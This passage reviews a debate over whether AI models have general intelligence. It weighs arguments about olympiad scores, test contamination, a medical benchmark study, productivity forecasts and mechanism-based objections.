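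They are right not to require the third, since almost no human would qualify. Their use of many kinds of evidence is also an advantage. But they describe this as the way we judge intelligence in people, and a gold medal is much weaker evidence of simpler abilities in a model than in a person, as Claude Fable 5's low score on the visual problems suggests.

In their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse defenders of moving the goalposts by weakening the definition. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. They argue that high test scores don't establish this ability, because developers train models on the tests or on similar material, and because different processes can produce the same behaviour. In 1964, for instance,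 pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

Their best evidence comes from medicine. They cite a study in which models still answered correctly after researchers removed information needed to answer, and became unreliable after small changes to the questions. A model that answers without the necessary information must be getting there some other way, so its original score overstates its ability. Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a report that few firms have earned meaningful returns from it. The estimate is a forecast, and firms can be slow to make use of even a very capable system. They also object that models lack lasting goals of their own, which matters under Legg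 and Hutter's definition but not if general intelligence means being able to do many kinds of task.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that we already know how language models generate text, and that this process explains their behaviour without assuming that they understand anything. He would accept general intelligence in a machine only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for what it did. But a machine's mechanism always accounts for what it does, so no machine could meet this condition, however capable. If neuroscientists explained all human behaviour in terms of neurons, we wouldn't decide that people had never understood anything. The objection would be reasonable if it concerned a particular mechanism, such as looking up memorised answers, because a tester could then check whether that mechanism was enough to explain the machine's answers.

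*Turing cycles* (2026) criticises Chen and colleagues for slipping from general intelligence to artificial general intelligence as if the two terms meant the same. Its more fundamental objection is that their question may not be worth asking. Part of the dispute is about words. Both sides can accept that models win olympiad medals and fail some puzzles that most people solve, and still disagree about whether to call that general intelligence. They disagree about facts when they make different predictions about how models will do on unfamiliar problems, and testers can check those predictions without settling the definition.
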